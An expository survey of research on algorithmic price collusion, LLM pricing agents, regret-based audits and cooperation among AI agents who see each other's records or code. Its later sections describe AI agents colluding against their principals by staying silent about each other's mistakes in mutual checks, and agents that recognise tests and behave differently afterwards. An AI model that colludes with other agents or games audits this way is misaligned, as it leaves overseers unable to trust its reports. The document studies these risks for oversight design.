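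Each program keeps a table. It has a row for every pair of prices that the two sellers could have charged in the last round and a column for every price the program could charge now, which makes 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell contains an estimate of what the program will earn, now and later, if it charges that price in that situation. After each round, the program updates the cell it has just used:

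new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new row)

The learning rate α, here 0.15, sets how fast new experience replaces old. At first the programs choose almost all their prices at random, so that they try every cell. They experiment less and less, and eventually always pick the price with the highest estimate.

Suppose both sellers have been charging 1.80. Each earns 0.327 a round, which is worth 0.327 / (1 − 0.95) = 6.53 if it continues forever. One program's table has too high an estimate for a cut to 1.60, at 6.60, so the program tries it. The program earns 0.363 in that round, but the next round starts in the row for an own price of 1.60 and a rival price of 1.80. The rival usually responds by cutting its own price, so the best estimate in that row is only 6.25. This gives the cut a new value of 0.363 + 0.95 × 6.25 = 6.30, and the program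 lowers its estimate to 0.85 × 6.60 + 0.15 × 6.30 = 6.56. A second try with the same result lowers the estimate to 6.52, which is below 6.53, so the program goes back to charging 1.80.

The rival can respond this way only because it sees the cut. Its table has separate rows for rounds after both sellers charged 1.80 and rounds after the other seller undercut it, so it can learn a high price for the first case and a low price for the second. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory of past prices, profits stayed close to the competitive level.

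They measured collusion by the profit gain, which is 0 per cent if sellers earn competitive profits and 100 per cent if they earn monopoly profits. The average gain was 85 per cent in their main experiment, and it stayed between 70 and 90 per cent across different learning rates and amounts of experimenting.

To find out what kept prices up, the researchers waited until the programs had settled, forced one of them to cut its price for a single round, and then let it choose freely again. The other program lowered its price from the shared 1.78 to about 1.54 in the next round, whatever the size of the forced cut. In most cases both were back at the old price after five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

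The programs never learned grim trigger. While they are experimenting, one will sooner or later cut its price by chance, and grim trigger would then keep both in a price war permanently. Like the students who forgave a single bad signal, the programs sustained a high price by returning to it after a punishment.

Calvano and colleagues consider perfect monitoring a reasonable assumption for many online marketplaces, because Amazon lets sellers' software look up any product's current and past prices. The programs' learning time is less realistic. With a moderate amount of experimenting, they took about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would be 590 days for a shop that changes its price every minute, although prices began to rise much earlier. Adding sellers weakened the collusion only gradually. The profit gain was 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four, although people in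 laboratory markets almost never collude when there are four sellers.

### When programs see only the market price

*Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether hiding rivals' actions prevents collusion. In its simulated market, modelled on Green and Porter's, firms choose how much to produce. Demand is high or low at random, and each program sees only last round's market price. At average demand, two firms would each produce 100 units at a price of 100 if they competed, and 75 units at a price of 150 if they colluded perfectly.

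The programs learned temporary price wars, much like those in Green and Porter's theory. This is surprising because a program that remembers only one round cannot count how long a war has lasted. The wars end because the programs learned to raise output more after a large fall in price than after a small one. After a large fall they raise output sharply, the price recovers a little, the next response is weaker, and the war fades out. With a fixed response, such as producing 100 whenever the price fell below 120, two programs would keep the price at about 100 and the war would never end. Weak demand can set off a war just as cheating can.

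The table shows the average profit gain in four versions of the market.

| What each program sees | Steady demand | Changing demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms' last quantities | 84.16% | 79.72% |
| Only the last market price | 89.60% | 76.25% |

When demand is steady, a program can work out its rival's quantity exactly from the price. It does slightly better with the price alone than with quantities, perhaps because a smaller table is easier to learn. To remove that advantage, Calvano and colleagues compared how much each kind of program lost when demand began to change. Programs that saw quantities lost 4.4 percentage points, and programs that saw only the price lost 13.4. The difference, 8.9 points, is the effect of poorer monitoring. When demand varied by up to a sixth above or below the average, the difference rose to about 18 points, but the programs still achieved 72 per cent of the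 possible gain.

Hiding the programs' quantities from each other made little difference to buyers. If output were constant, a profit gain of 76 per cent would mean a price of about 126, compared with 128 when the quantities were visible and 100 under competition. A regulator that hid firms' individual figures but left a market price visible could therefore expect somewhat weaker collusion between programs like these, but not competition.

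### Language models that set prices

Language-model agents settle on a price much faster than Q-learning programs because they already learned something about markets from their training text. In the model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, the patience a seller needs to keep colluding, T / (T + qD), falls as its rival's chance q of noticing a price cut rises.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 5 and 1, T and D are both 2. Suppose seller A notices every cut that B makes, but B notices only one in five of A's. Collusion then requires a discount factor of at least 0.50 for B and 0.83 for A. If both have a discount factor of 0.80, collusion fails because A, the better-informed seller, is not patient enough. The model leaves out false alarms and allows only two prices.

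The study then tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning. In each round, an agent received its unit cost, its discount factor, its own previous plan, its prices, sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds and, unless the test withheld them, its rival's past prices. Agents were not told how demand worked. A run ended when the agents' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Each version of the experiment had ten runs.

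Two patient agents that saw each other's prices settled after about 195 rounds at an average of $1.80, 22 per cent above the competitive price of $1.47. Two agents with a discount factor of zero charged the competitive price. A patient agent paired with one of these settled 10 per cent above the competitive price. When both agents were patient but only one could see the other's prices, the average price was $1.58, or 7 per cent above the competitive price.

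In one run with unequal data, the agent that could not see its rival kept its price at $1.60. The better-informed agent tried $1.65 to get the other to follow, got no response, and eventually settled at $1.55. The Melbourne petrol market had a similar pattern after Coles lost access to its rivals' prices, yet margins there rose. When one seller holds its price steady and the other charges slightly less, the result is between competition and full collusion. The two agents ended up with lower prices because they would otherwise have reached $1.80, while the petrol chains gained because their prices used to fall to cost at the end of each cycle.

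The experiment had no version in which neither agent saw the other's prices, so it cannot show how a ban on sharing data would affect a whole market. A check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini also complicates the result. Two patient agents charged an average of $2.31 with equal data, 57 per cent above the competitive price, and $2.09 with unequal data, 42 per cent above it. But $2.31 is so far above the monopoly price of $1.92 that many customers would leave, and two sellers that both charged it would earn only about 7 per cent more than under competition. At $2.09, they would earn about 43 per cent more. In that check, hiding one seller's prices lowered what customers paid and probably raised the sellers' profits.

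### More sellers, and sellers of different kinds

The study also varied the number of DeepSeek agents. It compared every price with the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47, but the competitive price falls as sellers join the market. The last two columns below instead use the competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated from the same demand formula.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Competitive price for this number | Above that price |
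|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Three agents reached the three-seller monopoly price of $2.00. Four agents took more than twice as long to settle, and five did not settle within 1,000 rounds. The study concluded that collusion breaks down as sellers join, as Stigler would have expected. The corrected figures support a weaker conclusion, since customers of five sellers still paid 15 per cent more than under competition.

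Agents of different kinds had more trouble coordinating. A language model paired with an already trained Q-learning program never settled, and prices ended 2 per cent above the competitive level if the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8 per cent above it if learning continued. The language model kept trying to hold a steady price, while the Q-learning program jumped between prices. This may be due more to the programs never having met before than to a lasting incompatibility, because 1,000 rounds is very little time for Q-learning. A 32-billion-parameter agent and a 14-billion-parameter one did settle, at 21 per cent above the competitive price. That was almost as high as the price two equal agents reached, but settling took more than twice as long.

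*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested mixtures of models more thoroughly. Each of four sellers used the cheapest model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, with its reasoning set to the lowest level. Every seller saw all four prices from the last 20 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Lee ran each of eleven mixtures 20 times, for 200 rounds per run, and the table shows seven of them.

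| Four sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

All the sellers had the same information, so the differences came from the models. GPT sellers drifted to prices so high that they earned less than they would have by competing. Mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion. The average profit gain was 31 per cent in mixed markets and 40 per cent in single-model markets, but the difference is not statistically significant. Markets that paired Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek ended up more collusive than the average of the two single-model markets. The market with one seller of each kind was much less collusive.

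The opening price explains much of this. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both far above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stayed at the level they had reached. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, however, they settled at the opening price of 3.00, and each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit. The experiment used only small models, one prompt and one market, and Lee expects the ranking of the models to change as companies replace them.

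### High prices without punishment

After round 30, Lee's sellers rarely punished undercutting. When a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers cut their own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude sellers 18 per cent. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while its three rivals stayed at 2.05 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 in that round. Because retaliation was so rare, such a cut would probably have been profitable overall, so the threat of punishment cannot explain the high prices. Prices stayed high because the programs had stopped looking for a better price.

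Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that Q-learning programs can get stuck in the same way. Suppose every cell of both tables starts at zero, and both programs happen to charge 1.80 each time they experiment. Their estimates for 1.80 rise above zero, while those for 1.60 stay at zero because neither program has tried it. When the experimenting ends, both choose the price with the higher estimate and keep charging 1.80. This can happen without either program having a plan to punish undercutting, because neither has learned that undercutting is profitable.

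The proof gives a minimum probability for this outcome based on a single lucky sequence of choices, so it shows that the lock-in can happen but not how often. The same argument works for the competitive price, so chance in the early rounds can decide whether customers pay more. Chica and colleagues call high prices "genuine" collusion when they rest on rewards and punishments, and "spurious" collusion when they survive because the programs never found the profitable price cut.

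Some researchers think spurious collusion is common. Abada and Lambin, cited by Chica and colleagues, blame poor exploration for much of what looks like collusion between Q-learning programs. According to Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues re-examined the programs in the 2020 price-setting experiment and found too little evidence that they systematically learn collusive strategies. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem, pointing to an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which programs with no memory of past moves restrained their output even more than programs with a memory. Without a memory, the programs could not have been punishing each other. Calvano and colleagues base their own case for genuine collusion on the forced price cuts and on the near-competitive profits of programs without a memory.

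Pricing programs can also charge high prices because they misjudge demand. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, a 2026 survey, describes a comparison of Q-learning programs without a memory. The programs charged competitive prices when they learned after each round what every possible price would have earned. Those that learned only the result of the price they had charged made statistical mistakes and charged more. The extra information that made the market more competitive was about each seller's own sales, not its rival's conduct.

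*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) considers pricing programs that do not respond to competitors at all. Such programs cannot threaten anyone, but prices can still end up above the competitive level, as in the model of the Melbourne petrol stations. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) would not count this as a collusive agreement, which requires firms to settle on a target and a punishment.

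High prices between programs that can see each other therefore don't prove that visibility caused them. The best evidence comes from experiments that change only what the programs see. Removing memory brought Q-learning sellers close to competitive outcomes, and replacing rivals' quantities with a noisy price lowered their profit gain by 9 to 18 points. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reports that when sellers change their prices at different times, as most real sellers do, the degree of collusion depends strongly on what information the programs use to set them.

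### What a seller's log can tell an overseer

An overseer can use a seller's own log even if no rival sees it. Hartline and colleagues propose a test based on regret, which is the extra profit a seller could have made by charging different prices if everyone else had behaved the same way. A competing seller charges roughly the best price for itself, so its regret is close to zero. A seller that helps keep a price high earns less, round after round, than it could have by undercutting, so its regret is higher.

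In their example, two sellers offer one product each, and buyers arrive one at a time. The amount a buyer would be willing to pay for each product is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Each buyer chooses the product for which this amount exceeds the price by more, or buys nothing if both prices are too high. Seller 1 has a cost of 0.10 and seller 2 a cost of 0.20. In competition they would charge about 0.50 and 0.55, but they collude at 0.60 and 0.66. The table shows what seller 1 would earn from 1,000 buyers at various prices while seller 2 charges 0.66.

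| Seller 1's price | Buyers out of 1,000 | Profit if its cost is 0.10 | Profit if its cost were 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 422 | 177 | 110 |
| 0.56 | 382 | 176 | 115 |
| 0.60 | 342 | 171 | 116 |
| 0.64 | 302 | 163 | 115 |

At its true cost, seller 1 earns 171 per 1,000 buyers and could have earned 177 by charging 0.52, so its regret is about 6.

The overseer needs to know how many buyers would have paid 0.52 when the seller was charging 0.60. The test therefore requires the program to try other prices occasionally, and to log each price it posts, the probability with which it chose that price, and whether the buyer bought. Suppose the program posts 0.52 with probability 1/20. Over 10,000 rounds, it posts that price about 500 times and makes about 211 sales at it. Dividing 211 by 1/20 gives an estimate of 4,220 sales, or 42 per cent of buyers, if it had always charged 0.52.

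Such estimates need a lot of data. With 500 trials, the profit at 0.52 is uncertain by about 18 per 1,000 buyers, three times the regret the overseer is trying to detect. Reducing the uncertainty to the size of the regret would take about 90,000 rounds. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) acknowledge in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that their method is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

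Comparing a seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned would miss some collusion. Suppose seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, which is also seller 2's price. No single price would have earned seller 1 more, because it makes so much from the buyers it can identify. But in the rounds when it charged 0.66, it would have earned more at 0.60. Hartline and colleagues therefore check each price separately, and call the result calibrated regret. Checking each price separately also protects honest sellers. Hotels in a business district may all raise their rates on weekdays, and they pass the test if the weekday rate is the best response to weekday demand.

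The overseer does not need the program's code or the rivals' records. The 2024 version of the test required a program to have some chance of choosing each possible price in every round, which many sellers would dislike. The 2025 version drops this rule and instead uses the worst assumption the data allow about prices the seller never tried.

### Costs that the overseer does not know

The test is much weaker if the overseer does not know the seller's cost. Hartline and colleagues let a seller pass if its prices make sense for at least one cost in the range the overseer considers plausible. The last column of the table shows that if seller 1's cost were 0.26, its collusive price of 0.60 would be the best of the four, and its regret would be almost zero. An overseer who allows costs of up to 0.30 would clear seller 1. Seller 2, whose true cost is 0.20, would pass if the overseer accepted a cost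 of about 0.38.

Programs can pass the test this way without being designed to deceive. Hartline and colleagues simulated Q-learning sellers that used their true costs and had settled on high prices. The test measured high regret when the overseer's range of possible costs was narrow and accurate, but low regret when the range extended far above the true cost. They suggest that the overseer then investigate what costs are reasonable in that market. Pricing software suppliers could also log the costs their clients enter.

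The method also assumes that a seller's cost stays the same, which may be roughly true of headphones over a few weeks. But the wholesale price of petrol changes daily, so an overseer would have to adapt the test before using it on the petrol stations in the field studies.

### Why looking for punishment misses some cases

An overseer could instead look for sellers punishing price cuts, since economists usually define collusion by such punishment. But when collusion is stable, nobody cuts prices, so a log of settled prices may contain no punishments at all. The overseer would have to obtain the program and, as Calvano and colleagues did, force a price cut to see how it responds. Real pricing programs respond to so many inputs that nobody can test them all, and a seller could hide the punishment during a test, as Volkswagen hid its diesel engines' emissions.

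Even a perfect test of this kind would clear programs that keep prices high without retaliating. If the overseer forced a cut on two programs that had never learned that undercutting pays, it might see no retaliation. Most of Lee's settled Claude and Gemini sellers would also ignore a first cut. The regret test would catch both, because it checks only whether a different price would have earned more. It would also flag sellers that just price badly, such as the GPT sellers whose prices drifted above the monopoly level. Hartline and colleagues accept this, because a profit-seeking seller has no good reason to use a program that does not optimise when better ones are easy to find.

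*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) describes a way to assess collusion from a pricing program's learned strategy, without data on demand or costs. A strategy graph has a point for every pair of prices that two sellers could charge and an arrow from each point to the pair they would charge next. Calvano and colleagues drew such graphs for their Q-learning sellers. In 92 per cent of sessions, every starting point eventually led back to the same high prices, usually after a period of low prices. In the 2026 study, two measures of a graph's structure matched the degree of collusion more closely as the programs' discount factor rose. This suggests that the method works less well for programs that give little weight to future profits. The overseer also needs a copy of the strategy, which sellers have reasons to keep secret.

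A regret test can also single out the seller that gained least. In the model of the Melbourne petrol stations, the station with a margin of 12 cents would fail because it would have earned more at 9. Its rival earned more, with a margin of 10 cents, but would pass because that margin was its best response. Lee found a similar pattern among the language models, where Gemini sellers kept the price up and earned less than the Claude or DeepSeek sellers that priced just below them. Lee warns that rules aimed at the price leader would penalise the seller that profited least, while rules aimed at the seller that profited most would catch a follower that never raised its price.

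## AI agents that can see each other's record or code

Users of a shared computing cluster gain when AI agents cooperate, unlike customers of AI sellers, so the cluster's manager may want the agents to see one another's actions. Several experiments published in 2026 tested whether this makes language-model agents cooperate more. Most also changed something else, such as how much the agents remembered or whether they met the same partner again. Two of the few that varied only what agents saw of one another reached opposite results.

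### Individual records or only the total

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, play a public-goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, an agent could put up to 20 tokens into a common pool, which was multiplied by five and split equally. Each contributed token therefore returned five tokens to the group but only half a token to the agent that gave it. All agents learned the size of the pool after each round. The researchers varied how many agents could also see one another's past contributions.

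The group did best when nobody could see individual contributions. Its total payoff, with later rounds counting for less, fell from 9,299 to 5,514 when all agents could see what each one gave. Under the game's rules, those totals imply that agents gave about 66 per cent of their tokens in the first case and 29 per cent in the second.

The theory of repeated games doesn't explain such a fall. If all ten agents give everything, each earns 100 a round. One that keeps its tokens earns 110 once, and then 20 a round if the others stop giving. The temptation is 10 and the deterrence 80, so a discount factor of 0.11 is enough to sustain full cooperation. The agents didn't need individual records to sustain it, because the pool's exact size already reveals that somebody has held back.

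The agents used the records to copy one another. In the logs, an agent's next contribution moved towards what the agents it could see had just given, so low contributions spread. Something similar happened when people in market experiments copied their most profitable rival, although these agents could not see one another's earnings.

Copying helped in other games. When the agents had to choose numbers that added up to a hidden target, full visibility reduced the average miss by about a third. But full visibility lowered payoffs by about a third in a game where ten agents each decide whether to go to a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than seven go. Of the six games, this one is the most like the computing cluster. Agents tended to avoid what the others had just done, so when they all reacted to the same record, they swung together between crowding the bar and leaving it empty.

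Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, found that showing individual records helped sustain contributions. Groups of ten agents, running on GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash or DeepSeek-V3, played a similar public-goods game for ten rounds. In half of the sessions, agents saw what each member gave, and in the other half they saw only the average. Agents typically began by giving about 55 per cent of their wealth. In the baseline condition, this share fell by about 3 percentage points a round when agents saw only the average, but showing individual contributions cancelled the decline. Showing them had about as large an effect as adding one agent programmed to give everything.

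The two studies used different models, prompts and payoffs, so it is unclear why their results differ. Small models may be quicker to copy whatever they see, but neither study tested this. Hu and colleagues also ran only three sessions for each combination of conditions.

An agent's good public record may be a poor guide to what it does when nobody is watching. In the same study, GPT-4.1 gave a larger share than it expected from the others only when contributions were public and two of the ten agents always gave everything. After the ten rounds, each agent played a single round with strangers and no history, and most went back to acting in their own interest.

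*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) tested agents in a game about a shared natural resource. Agents that could observe their neighbours attacked more often, but more of the resource survived and the agents coexisted better.

### How far back the record goes

An agent's operator can also choose how much of the past the agent sees. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied this from 0 to 80 rounds in games of up to 500 rounds. They tested seven models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public-goods game. Each agent played with copies of itself, and its prompt gave a high probability of another round, such as 99 per cent.

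Agents that saw no history hardly ever cooperated in some of the games. Seeing the last two rounds raised cooperation sharply for most models. Showing them more of the past then reduced it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table shows three of the largest falls.

| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | Cooperation with 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
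| Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 51.2% | 9.5% |

In the other ten combinations, agents cooperated at least 95 per cent of the time however much they could see.

Liu and colleagues explain the falls in cooperation much as Green and Porter would explain a price war that nobody ends. One stray defection provokes another, and a long record keeps both in view for dozens of rounds. To test whether prompt length was the cause, they kept the length the same but replaced the real history with invented rounds of cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered. An agent that sees 80 rounds could in principle ignore all but the last two, so a longer record doesn't reduce its options. These models did not ignore the older rounds, whereas the students who played with noisy signals often forgave a single bad signal.

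Training can also increase cooperation without shortening the record. Liu and colleagues trained one model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all taken from the public-goods game. With 80 rounds visible, this raised its cooperation by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games.

### Reputation among changing partners

Agents that deal with many strangers may not meet the same partner again, but they can still reward good conduct if they can see how their current partner treated others. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four games. The scores below are average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

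| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| A single round | 0.07 |
| Same partner, with the last three rounds visible | 0.59 |
| New partner every round, with the partner's recent record visible | 0.32 |
| The same, with the records of the partner's past partners as well | 0.23 |

In theory, the additional records should help agent A tell whether B defected against C to cheat or to punish C for cheating someone else. The agents did no better with this information, though the gap between 0.32 and 0.23 is too small to show that it hurt them. They also used simple records badly, cooperating less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

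A reputation system could instead have a language model judge each agent's conduct and publish a score. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) concludes that current models tend to be too forgiving as judges and can fail to prevent exploitation in the long run.

Agents did better in *CoopEval* when they could make binding arrangements. They scored 0.70 when they could hand their decision to a neutral program with published rules, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts to pay one another for cooperating. None of these experiments used the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may use records better or exploit them more skilfully.

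### A program that cooperates with its own copy

Unlike a log of past actions, an agent's source code can show what it will do. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other's code before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player gains by submitting a different one.

Two players each submit a program to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program can read the other's text. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. One possible program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and earn 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at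 most 1, so neither gains by switching.

This works in a single round because the punishment comes at the same time as the defection. The defector never collects the 5, so players who care nothing about the future can still cooperate.

The arrangement is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that changing one comment in the code, which has no effect on what the program does, is enough to make the two programs defect. Two companies would need exactly the same code for their programs to cooperate.

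### A program that asks for proof

A more flexible program searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) is an early study of such programs.

When two copies of this program meet, each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other does. This seems circular, so it isn't obvious what they will do. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, settles the question, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies it to these programs. The reasoning is as follows. Let C be the statement that both copies cooperate, and let L be the statement "if L has a proof, then C is true". Logicians have a standard way of constructing statements that refer to themselves, as L does.

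1. Suppose that L has a proof.
2. A computer can check that proof, so the fact that L has a proof is itself provable.
3. That fact and L together give a proof of C.
4. Both copies are looking for a proof of C, so they find it and cooperate, which makes C true.

These steps show that if L has a proof, C is true. That is what L states, so the steps prove L. Since L has a proof, C is true and both copies cooperate. The argument holds only if the programs search through long enough proofs.

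No other program can take advantage of this one, because it cooperates only after proving that the other will, and whatever it proves is true. If a player switches to a program that defects against it, this one defects too, and the player earns 1 instead of 3. Unlike the program that looks for an exact copy, it can cooperate with programs whose code is different.

### Reading code in practice

Proofs about ordinary software are hard to find. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received one another's code. Analysing that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

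Language models can now read such code fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 programs written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

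A simple calculation suggests this could be accurate enough. Suppose each agent cooperates if it judges the other's program to be cooperative, and each judgement is right with probability p, independently of the other. With payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, such a program earns 1 + 3p − p² on average against another like it. A program that always defects earns 5 − 4p against the cooperative program, because it gains only when the other misjudges it. The cooperative program does better when p is above about 0.63. At 0.88 it earns 2.87, and the defector earns 1.48.

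The calculation leaves out deception, since a player may write a program that looks cooperative but isn't. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi-K2 agents write programs for repeated games in which each agent could read the other's previous program. Agents instructed to deceive when it would help tried feints but did not do substantially better than their opponents, though stronger models might.

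### When programs know only part of each other

Agents from different companies will rarely show each other their full code. Each may know only which model the other runs on, or how it responded to a few test questions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models such cases by giving each program a belief, which is a list of the programs it might be facing and the probability of each.

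A program cooperates if it assigns enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with, and its caution level sets how much is enough. Suppose a program assigns a 50 per cent probability to facing a copy of itself, 35 per cent to facing a program that always cooperates, and 15 per cent to facing one that always defects. If it would cooperate with the first two, their combined probability is 85 per cent, so it cooperates at a caution level of 0.8 but defects at 0.9. A program that cooperates on partial knowledge can be exploited, because the opponent may turn out to be the defector.

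Transparency in the model ranges from 0, where a program's belief carries no information about its opponent, to 1, where the belief identifies the opponent exactly. Values in between measure how much of the initial uncertainty the belief removes. With eight possible programs, a transparency of 0.14 leaves a program about as uncertain as if six opponents were equally likely, and 0.48 leaves it about as uncertain as if three were.

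Duclaux and colleagues used eight programs, including the one that requires proof, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The payoffs were 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector and −1 for the other player. They worked out the equilibria at each level of transparency. They also simulated populations that started from random mixtures of programs, in which programs that earned more than average became more common.

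The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium. Two kinds of partial knowledge were tested. In the first, a program is likely to confuse opponents that behave alike, and in the second, it is likely to confuse opponents with similar code.

| Caution level | Similar behaviour is hard to tell apart | Similar code is hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
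| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. In the middle column, with a caution level of 0.8 and a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium is mutual defection. At a transparency of 0.48, full cooperation is possible, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

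The simulations also suggest which equilibrium players will reach. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, even when all 1,000 simulated populations end up cooperating. But the simulations start from random mixtures of eight programs, which rarely resemble a population where nearly everyone defects, and such a population may be the more realistic starting point.

Information about an opponent is useful only if it is tied to what the opponent does. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the other, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary single round, here mutual defection. An identifier that showed only an agent's owner would therefore not sustain cooperation in a single round, though it could help others punish the owner later. Test questions have the same weakness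 if an agent can recognise a test and behave differently afterwards.

The thresholds depend on the eight programs chosen. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs designed to defect against particular opponents, 97.5 per cent of populations still reached full cooperation at full transparency. A bigger problem is that the outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. The table assumes one answer. Under the other, 95.9 per cent of populations cooperate fully at full transparency, but at high caution levels cooperation can appear at low transparency, disappear as transparency rises and then return.

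### Who gains when agents cooperate

Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to model AI agents colluding against the people they work for. For example, a company might have two agents check each other's work, where each gains by reporting the other's mistakes and loses if its own are reported. In their payoff table, "cooperate" then means staying silent. Both agents do better if both stay silent than if both report, but the company never learns about the mistakes.

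A transparency of 0.48 would therefore help the cluster's manager but harm this company. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that people who design such checks should control how much the agents can learn about one another. Tewolde and colleagues give a similar warning about their own work, because an arrangement that helps agents cooperate can also help them collude. Duclaux and colleagues also cite a report by the evaluator METR on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example of AI agents working together even when this seemed against their individual interests.

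Hiding logs and code from the agents may not be enough to prevent collusion. Two agents that know they run on the same model could predict each other fairly well, and an agent's model may be easy to guess from the way it writes. A company could have models from different developers check each other, but they could still learn about each other over many rounds.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner see readable code as a benefit for overseers, since auditors and regulators can inspect and test a program before it acts. Companies could file their agents' code with an auditor and keep it from one another. The auditor could then look for programs that cooperate only with their own kind, and the agents would have less to base such cooperation on. The cluster's manager might instead prefer to publish the code to everyone. Neural networks make either plan harder, because nobody can yet read a large model's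 weights the way a person reads the short programs in these experiments.
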